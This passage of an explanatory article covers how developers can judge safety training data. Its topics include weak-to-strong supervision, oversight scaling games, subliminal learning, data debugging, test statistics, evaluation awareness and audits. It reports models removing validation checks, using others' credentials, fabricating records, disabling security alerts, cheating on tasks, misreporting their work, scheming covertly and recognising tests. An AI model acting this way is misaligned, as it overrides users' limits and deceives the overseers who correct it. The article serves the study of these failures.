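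Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Students began to beat their supervisors only later in pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining may not be strictly necessary, because others have found the effect without it in specific mathematical settings. For language models, though, the result fits the idea that weak labels mostly direct a model to something it has already learned. A model trained on a lot of text about theft and consent probably has the concepts it needs to judge a request to break into a neighbour's wifi. It is much less likely to have a concept for a kind of harm that nobody has described.

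### When the student does worse

In the experiments so far, the supervisor had trained on the same kind of data that it later labelled. Overseers won't always have that advantage. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs affected by one of 19 types of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19 types, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

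Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one. The student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, then adjusts the weights as it trains on the rest. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no correct labels. They also tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, with small models trained on helpfulness labels but asked to judge harmlessness. Across their preference tasks, they report a 33 percent improvement over the best alternative method.

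A student can also fail on particular examples even when its average accuracy is good. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases in which the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. They trained Llama models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, using either SFT or RL for the supervisor and the student. An error counted as a blind spot if the student gave the correct response less than a 25 percent chance of being the better one, while the supervisor gave it between 25 and 75 percent. The table shows the share of the student's errors that were blind spots.

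| Supervisor's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT | RL | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RL | SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RL | RL | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In all four comparisons, the student had a larger share of blind-spot errors after RL than after SFT. This is worrying because RL is a standard part of training, and because a supervisor who is unsure about an example would find it hard to notice the student's mistake on it.

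Osooli and colleagues call these errors "deception", but they measured only confidence, so the results are not evidence that any model meant to deceive. They describe the analysis as exploratory because it covers eight combinations of data and training within one family of models. They also treat the human preference labels as correct, but audits have found many faults in both datasets. Some of the student's confident "errors" may therefore have been better judgements than the labels.

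### Why accuracy is not enough

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows mathematically that the most accurate supervisor available to a developer can be the wrong choice. A student inherits only the errors it can represent, so a supervisor with large errors that the student can't represent may be a better teacher than one with small errors that it can. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

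The student with an error of 6 did worse than its supervisors. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies only if the student can represent the correct answer exactly.

More unlabelled data won't always show a developer whether training a student on a weaker supervisor's labels will help or make things worse. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are identical, and only the correct answers differ. The student's error is higher than the supervisor's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Without correct labels, no method can reliably tell the two worlds apart, however many examples it uses.

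Comparing supervisors doesn't solve the problem either, because their disagreements don't reveal an error they all share. The method that Jeon and colleagues propose has this weakness because it starts training on the examples where every supervisor agrees. If they agree because they share a misconception, the student will learn it from the beginning.

A modest number of correct labels may be enough to choose between supervisors. Li and Cai find that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how complex the student's internal features are. Suppose a developer wants the best weighted mixture of five supervisors, and the correct labels have an average squared size of at most 1. By their formula, 400 correct labels keep the expected error added by choosing the wrong weights to 0.01 or less.

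Their results apply to students that combine fixed features in a simple way, with squared error, and their tests used only artificial data. They don't establish how often a supervisor's accuracy is misleading in practice. Even so, the two worlds are a counterexample to the idea that developers could always do without correct labels if they had enough weak ones.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones

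If developers need some correct labels, they also need to know how to divide their budget between correct and weak ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied this on ordinary language tasks, assuming that a correct label costs one dollar and a weak label from a 0.5-billion-parameter model costs ten cents. Mallen and Belrose trained an 8-billion-parameter model first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

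| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a very small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because a few dozen correct ones weren't enough to train the model. A mixture did best on medium budgets, and correct labels alone did best on large ones. At $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. Once the model had learned most of what it could from weak labels, spending the remaining money on correct labels improved it more.

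Label quality matters more, relative to quantity, as models grow. On a broad knowledge test, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels brought out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the same number didn't work reliably for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mallen and Belrose call this only weak evidence, and they tested few models. The result is consistent with the success of small, carefully written safety datasets, and it suggests that developers of the largest models should usually spend more on checking labels than on collecting them.

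It also matters which examples get the good labels. Mallen and Belrose bought correct labels for the examples the student was least certain about after its weak training. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. For safety data, this strategy would miss the errors that Osooli and colleagues found, because the student is confident about them. Checking examples the supervisor is unsure about might catch more of these errors, though neither study tested this.

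All of this assumes that developers can get correct labels if they pay enough. That is reasonable when labels are merely expensive, as they might be if a security expert needs a day to check one program. The assumption fails when no expert could judge the behaviour, and developers would then have to make the overseers better at judging it.

### Helping the overseer judge

One way to help a weaker overseer is to provide an AI assistant. Suppose a model has written a long program with a flaw that the overseer would never find alone. A second model, acting as a critic, could point to the faulty line and name an input that triggers the flaw. The overseer would then only have to check that claim by running the program on that input.

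In a debate, each model has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge hears both a misleading argument and the best case against it. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, which Mallen and Belrose cite, a judge who lacked some of the relevant information made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. They scored the players with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 10 games out of 11. They then estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings.

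Next, they calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step must succeed, so a chain of three steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, succeeds only 51 percent of the time. The table gives the success rates for overseeing a system whose general capability is 400 points above the first overseer's.

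| Game | Overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side of an argument is correct | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap grows. None comes close to the reliability that US regulators require of aircraft, which Engels and colleagues give as fewer than one fatal accident per 100,000 hours of flight.

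Debate did best. More capable judges made better decisions, while the ability of the debaters made almost no difference, presumably because two equally strong opponents cancel each other out. This pattern held on three of the four sets of questions. But the table may overstate debate's advantage, since a judge who guesses between two sides will be right about half the time. The result also depends on the debaters opposing each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. Some false positions may also be easier to defend than true ones.

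The other games are rougher guides to real oversight. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker models. That is mildly reassuring, but the flaws had to fit in one short program, while real attacks can spread across many files. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the AI escaped, so a convincing story might count for more than a workable plan. The players were models such as GPT-4o. Much more capable models exist now, so the exact percentages are probably out of date, though the differences between games may still hold.

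Burns and colleagues also tried something similar to the chain of overseers. They had a small model label data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This worked well for chess, but helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all with human preferences. So there is little reason to expect a long chain to make oversight work where a single large step fails.

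Assisting the overseer can be combined with weak-to-strong generalisation, because assistance improves the labels and generalisation can let the student learn better behaviour than those labels show. Assistance would be most useful for errors that every supervisor shares, since a student can't detect those by comparing the supervisors' labels.

### From small models to people

All the weak-label experiments above used a small model in place of a person. Burns and colleagues identify two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

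Human errors may be easier for a large model to copy than a small model's errors. Large models did better partly because they had trouble reproducing the mistakes of small ones. But pretraining teaches a language model to predict people, not small models, so a superhuman system might find its overseers' mistakes easy to predict. The fact that larger students copied fewer errors is therefore much less encouraging for human supervision than for supervision by small models.

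The strong model, GPT-4, had probably also seen many of the benchmark questions, or similar ones, in its pretraining data, along with correct answers written by people. If so, the weak labels only had to elicit what it had already learned. No text contains the correct judgement of behaviour that no human understands, so a superhuman system would have to find it in some other way.

Burns and colleagues partly addressed this concern with an experiment on images. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, so a model can outperform its supervisor without having already seen the answers. But people can easily recognise the categories used, and the pictures contained everything the newer model needed.

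Researchers could make the comparison more realistic by using people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest having primary-school children label data for the strongest available models. Non-experts could also label medical or legal data, with experts supplying the correct answers for the final check. Because a model may have seen the answers in pretraining, researchers could choose questions that experts settled only after its training data ended.

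A useful test would examine questions on which human supervisors share a mistake, particularly one that the model can predict. Suppose the supervisors are wrong on 1,000 questions, and three student models of increasing size repeat the mistake on 600, 400 and 200 of them. That would be good evidence that more capable models tend towards the truth even when they can predict what people would say. If the numbers rose from 200 to 600 instead, more capable models would be better at imitating their supervisors, and results from experiments with small supervisor models would be little evidence of how superhuman systems would behave.

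The student would then have to remain accurate when used as a reward model in RL. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, but they did not use them to train another model with RL, which would push that model towards responses the reward model mistakenly scores highly. If a reward model recovered 80 percent of the gap on a fixed test but then gave high scores to harmful responses during RL, that would be strong evidence against relying on this approach for safeguards.

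Even good results would have to be extrapolated to tasks without correct labels, because measuring how much of the gap a student model recovers requires comparing it with a model trained on correct labels. If the share recovered stayed level across many fields as the gap between human and model widened, it would be reasonable to expect it to hold somewhat beyond the widest gap anyone could measure. The chess results are a reason not to assume this, because the share recovered fell as the student model grew.

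## Can developers tell whether the data were good enough?

Developers could tolerate some uncertainty about how models learn from flawed data if they could find out, before release, whether a particular dataset was good enough. They can inspect the data, or train a model on them and test it. Inspection can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but developers then have to predict what a model will learn from the data. Testing measures what the model learned, though only in the situations the tests include.

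### Traits that don't show in the data

Inspecting training data can reveal a fault only if it leaves a visible trace in the examples. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that some faults don't. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes, they told one model, the teacher, to display a trait, for instance with the prompt "You are obsessed with cats", and had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, which included no mention of cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway, and might name cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a small open model.

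Subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student sharing an origin, which means that both started from the same base model or from closely matched ones. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the shared model has weights $w$, and fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by moving the weights a small distance $d$. The student starts at $w$ and learns to match the teacher's outputs on number sequences. If $J$ records how much each output changes with each weight, the two models' outputs differ by about $Jd$, and the student's first training step moves its weights by a multiple of $J^{\top}Jd$. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by $d$:

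$$d \cdot J^{\top}Jd = \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, even though the text has nothing to do with the trait. For a student that started from unrelated weights, $d$ has no particular meaning and the guarantee no longer holds.

This matters for safety data because developers often have a model write the examples that will train its successor, or even itself. If that model has a fault nobody has noticed, the examples could pass it on even if a person read and approved every one. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. If that is right, the risk is smaller for developers who train all the weights. But the researchers worked with open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how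 its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation is less certain for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### What inspection found in public preference data

Many faults leave traces, but they are hard to find among hundreds of thousands of examples. *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, describes a method for finding them. Before training, Goodfire passes a preference dataset through a model and records which concepts the model computes for each example. It uses those concepts to forecast what DPO will strengthen or suppress. The company reports that its forecasts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in what the models learned.

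Goodfire mostly studied Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the open OLMo models, and used another public set, Tulu 3, for its largest model. DPO on these datasets improved general performance but made the models substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. The company traced this partly to pairs in which the user put a harmful request inside a story, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. After Goodfire corrected for such examples, the models gained about as much in performance without losing their safeguards.

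Ordinary tests might have caught that problem, but probably not some of the others. Sycophancy hardly changed on average, yet the trained model had begun to praise users who asked nonsensical, profound-sounding questions about physics. When people asked for resources on sensitive topics, it supplied many more links, almost all of them invented. One group of pairs involved requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and kill the fish by passing gas. The chosen responses described this in vivid detail, while the rejected ones politely declined. The trained model then complied enthusiastically with such requests, which developers would be unlikely to think of testing for.

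Finding a fault was easier than repairing it. Goodfire only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the physics flattery. To test the method, the company added references to goblins to the training responses, which led the model to mention goblins in about half of its answers on unrelated subjects. The method found the cause and removed it. But a fault that affects half of all answers is fairly easy to find, so the test reveals little about how many subtle faults the method misses. Goodfire also sells the software, so independent replication would be valuable.

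Such replication is possible because the data are public; nobody outside a company can do it with the company's private data. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that Goodfire's researchers could change one component of the training process and measure the effect against the official models, instead of guessing which component was responsible.

### When AI systems write and check the data

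OpenAI now recommends inspecting data before the riskiest stage of training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning (RL) run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for both AI agents and people to review training datasets, so that RL doesn't reward a model for exploiting flawed tasks. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment.

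Review by agents is probably unavoidable at this scale, but it can be circular. One model writes the examples, a related model filters them, and another grades the next model's responses. Suppose the first model makes a mistake in 5 percent of examples, and the reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If the two models' errors are independent, 0.5 percent of examples remain faulty. But if four fifths of the mistakes come from a flaw the models share, and the reviewer catches none of those and still misses one in ten of the rest, 4.1 percent remain faulty. Adding more reviewers from the same family can't bring the figure below 4 percent. The reviewers would also agree almost perfectly, which the developer might take as a sign of quality.

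Anthropic had a similar problem in its work on blackmail, when the preference model it used to filter training examples seemed to share Claude's poor sense of how an agent should behave. In his reply to *Alignment is not solved*, Jacob Pfau suggests that such errors will become more common. Models can still learn from people's own writing what a clear explanation or a sensible chart looks like. As models move beyond human work, he argues, they will have to rely more on preference data, which are less reliable.

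A check from outside the loop would help if its errors had different causes from the loop's own. People who took no part in the original labelling could judge a random sample, as long as it included examples that the filters had discarded. If a filter wrongly discards every request about self-harm, checking the remaining labels won't reveal the gap. A reviewing model with a different origin from the model that wrote the data should also be less likely to make the same mistakes, and generating the data with a model unrelated to the one being trained would reduce the risk of subliminal learning. Models from different companies are only partly independent, though, because they are trained on much of the same public text, and they have failed on the same disguised requests. Where a developer can check an answer directly, for example by running a program, a second opinion isn't needed.

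Some faults will come to light only after training, so OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. If a model turned out to be deceptive, the developer could then find the examples it had written or graded and undo their influence. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another Chinese report, by 卜, describes a human check in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond.

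### No failures in 1,000 tests

However carefully a developer inspects the data, it will also want to test the resulting model. Suppose the model behaves safely in 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

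With 95 percent confidence, the developer can therefore say only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. That allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

Even the 0.3 percent limit holds only if the tests are independent and the judge catches every failure. If the 1,000 tests are really 50 scenarios with 20 variations each, and the model treats all the variations alike, the developer has only 50 independent results and the limit rises to about 6 percent. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit after 1,000 independent tests with no detected failures is 0.6 percent.

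The tests also have to resemble real use. If 1 percent of real requests are of a kind that the tests never included, the clean result doesn't show how often the safeguard would fail on those requests. It could fail on all of them, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer may also have left the same situations out of the training data, because people who don't think of a situation when they write examples are unlikely to think of it when they write tests.

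Small test sets are even less useful for choosing between datasets. Suppose cleaner data would halve a model's failure rate, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. In 1,000 tests of each model, the developer would expect two failures with the old data and one with the new, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. The developer would need roughly 23,500 tests of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

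### Searching for failures

Because random testing is inefficient at finding rare failures, developers also search for them. In Anthropic's automated audits, one model tries to provoke failures in another, and a third judges the results. Each audit starts from a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

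OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a similar approach that uses large amounts of computing power. OpenAI's auditors can change the task and its surroundings, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. Some models fabricated replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI verifies such findings and turns them into fixed tests for later models.

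An audit can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The auditor searches for failures, so its cases aren't a random sample of real use, and the formula for 1,000 clean tests doesn't apply. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if the auditor is capable and has plenty of time. But the auditor and the judge are models too, and if they share a misconception with the target, they may not flag its behaviour as a failure.

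Developers can observe real use instead of inventing scenarios, but they then find problems only after they occur. OpenAI discovered this way that an agent had disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to cover notifications from the monitoring system. Few people would have thought to include that misunderstanding in a training set or a test.

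### When the model recognises the test

All this assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. In 2025, Needham and colleagues examined whether nine leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 transcripts split evenly between the two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. But the models mistook many real conversations for tests.

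Training can increase this awareness even when nobody intends it. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that one measure of it rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over an OpenAI training run. OpenAI later found that as reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities continued, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or monitored.

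OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might have got better at recognising tests as well as better behaved. This possibility makes it harder to judge the safety data from the results.

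Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much that could matter. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a rate $m$. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$m_{\text{measured}} = (1-a)\,m$$

If $m$ is 10 percent and the model's behaviour when it believes the situation is real doesn't change, an increase in $a$ from 2 to 20.6 percent lowers the measured rate only from 9.8 to 7.9 percent. To explain all of o3's fall from 13 to 0.4 percent, $a$ would have to rise from 2 to about 97 percent. So better recognition of tests probably doesn't account for most of the improvement, unless the model recognised far more tests than its written reasoning showed.

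### Anthropic's evidence that the effect is small

Leike makes a similar argument about Claude. While training Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a dataset that caused a lot of evaluation awareness. The finished model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. If awareness had been producing the good scores, removing its source should have made them worse. Anthropic also estimated the effect of awareness with "whitebox" methods, which examine a model's internal activity. Leike's best guess is that this effect is small compared with the progress Anthropic has made. He adds that fixed tests, users' impressions and anecdotes are consistent with the audits.

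This is good evidence that Opus 4.5 wasn't behaving well only because it recognised it was being tested. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic also changed other parts of the training, and the model may still have recognised some tests without any sign that researchers could measure. Leike doesn't extend the claim to other companies' models. The case also shows that a dataset can have a fault that can't be found by checking its labels, since this one damaged the developer's ability to measure everything else.

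Anthropic has since become more cautious. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises the company's 2026 risk report, which says models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that current methods for measuring this are imperfect. A model might also deliberately underperform. Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but it doesn't want its safety argument to depend on realism alone.

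### Guessing the wrong purpose

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, even though a model that recognises a test might be expected to behave better in it.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. How the models interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that they were supposed to respect warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they took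 the warning to be a malicious instruction they should resist.

That comparison couldn't establish the cause, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the correct purpose of the test raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A developer who relied on the test could therefore reject good safety data because the model misunderstood the test's purpose. Still, models with higher scores tended to behave better in real use, which suggests that the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong failure rates. This conclusion is tentative because the study included only six models and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

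A small experiment with a newer model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice added one sentence to the start of a task that offered an opportunity to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The results may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the sentence identifies the task as a test and also hints that the test is about behaviour. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

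The same post shows how easy it is to misread a transcript. On peralice's wider benchmark, automated graders correctly flagged a few cases of cheating by Fable 5.2. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what its solution did. A human reviewer skimming the transcripts had believed the model's account, and the cases were so rare that they looked like grader errors until they were inspected more closely.

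### A model with known bad data

To check whether a set of safety tests would detect bad data, researchers can train a model on data they know to be bad. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic did this in August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. They trained a version of Claude on the worst RL tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating, and called the result Hacker Opus.

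Hacker Opus cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of ways. Yet on safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. It refused to help plan a terrorist attack or to escape to the open internet. It did such things only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have concluded that the training data were fine. Signs of a test made the model behave worse, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that they make a model behave better. In earlier experiments, training on insecure code made a model misbehave in general, and a narrow fault that spreads that widely is likely to show up in some test. But a fault that appears only when a task seems to be scored could go unnoticed until the model does a lot of such work.

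### What would justify confidence

Safety engineers in other industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy" in a given context. For safety training data, such an argument should include evidence that the developer's methods can find bad data.

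A developer could plant faults of many kinds, from mislabelled requests to tasks that reward cheating, in some copies of its dataset, leave other copies clean, and train a model on each. One team would inspect the data and another would test the models, without knowing what the faults were or which copies had them. If the teams found 20 out of 20 planted faults, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that they would miss no more than about 14 percent of similar faults. If they missed half, a clean report on the real dataset would be very weak evidence that the data were sound. Outsiders should invent some of the planted faults, since a developer will tend to plant the kinds it already knows how to find.

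The developer would also have to show that its tests predict real behaviour. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and its guidelines propose limits on how often a model may recognise tests during training. A run that exceeded those limits could not go ahead. A developer could strengthen this evidence by publishing its predicted failure rates before release and comparing them with the rates monitoring later finds. The monitoring would need its own error estimate, because it can miss misbehaviour too.

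Outsiders can't judge any of this without access to the data. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can see training and evaluation data, unreleased models and source code. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, and one of the claims it will assess is that training did not encourage models to work against their developers.

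In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It is reasonable to withhold trade secrets and hazardous material, but readers will sometimes have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

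In an audit of safety data, who chooses the sample matters as much as the right to publish. An assessor would need the annotators' instructions, the examples that filters discarded, and a record of which person or model wrote and graded each item. Most of all, it would need to draw its own random samples, because a sample picked by the developer wouldn't support a reliable estimate of the error rate. If the assessor checked 3,000 randomly chosen examples of one kind of request and found no errors, it could be 95 percent confident that the error rate for that kind was below about 0.1 percent.
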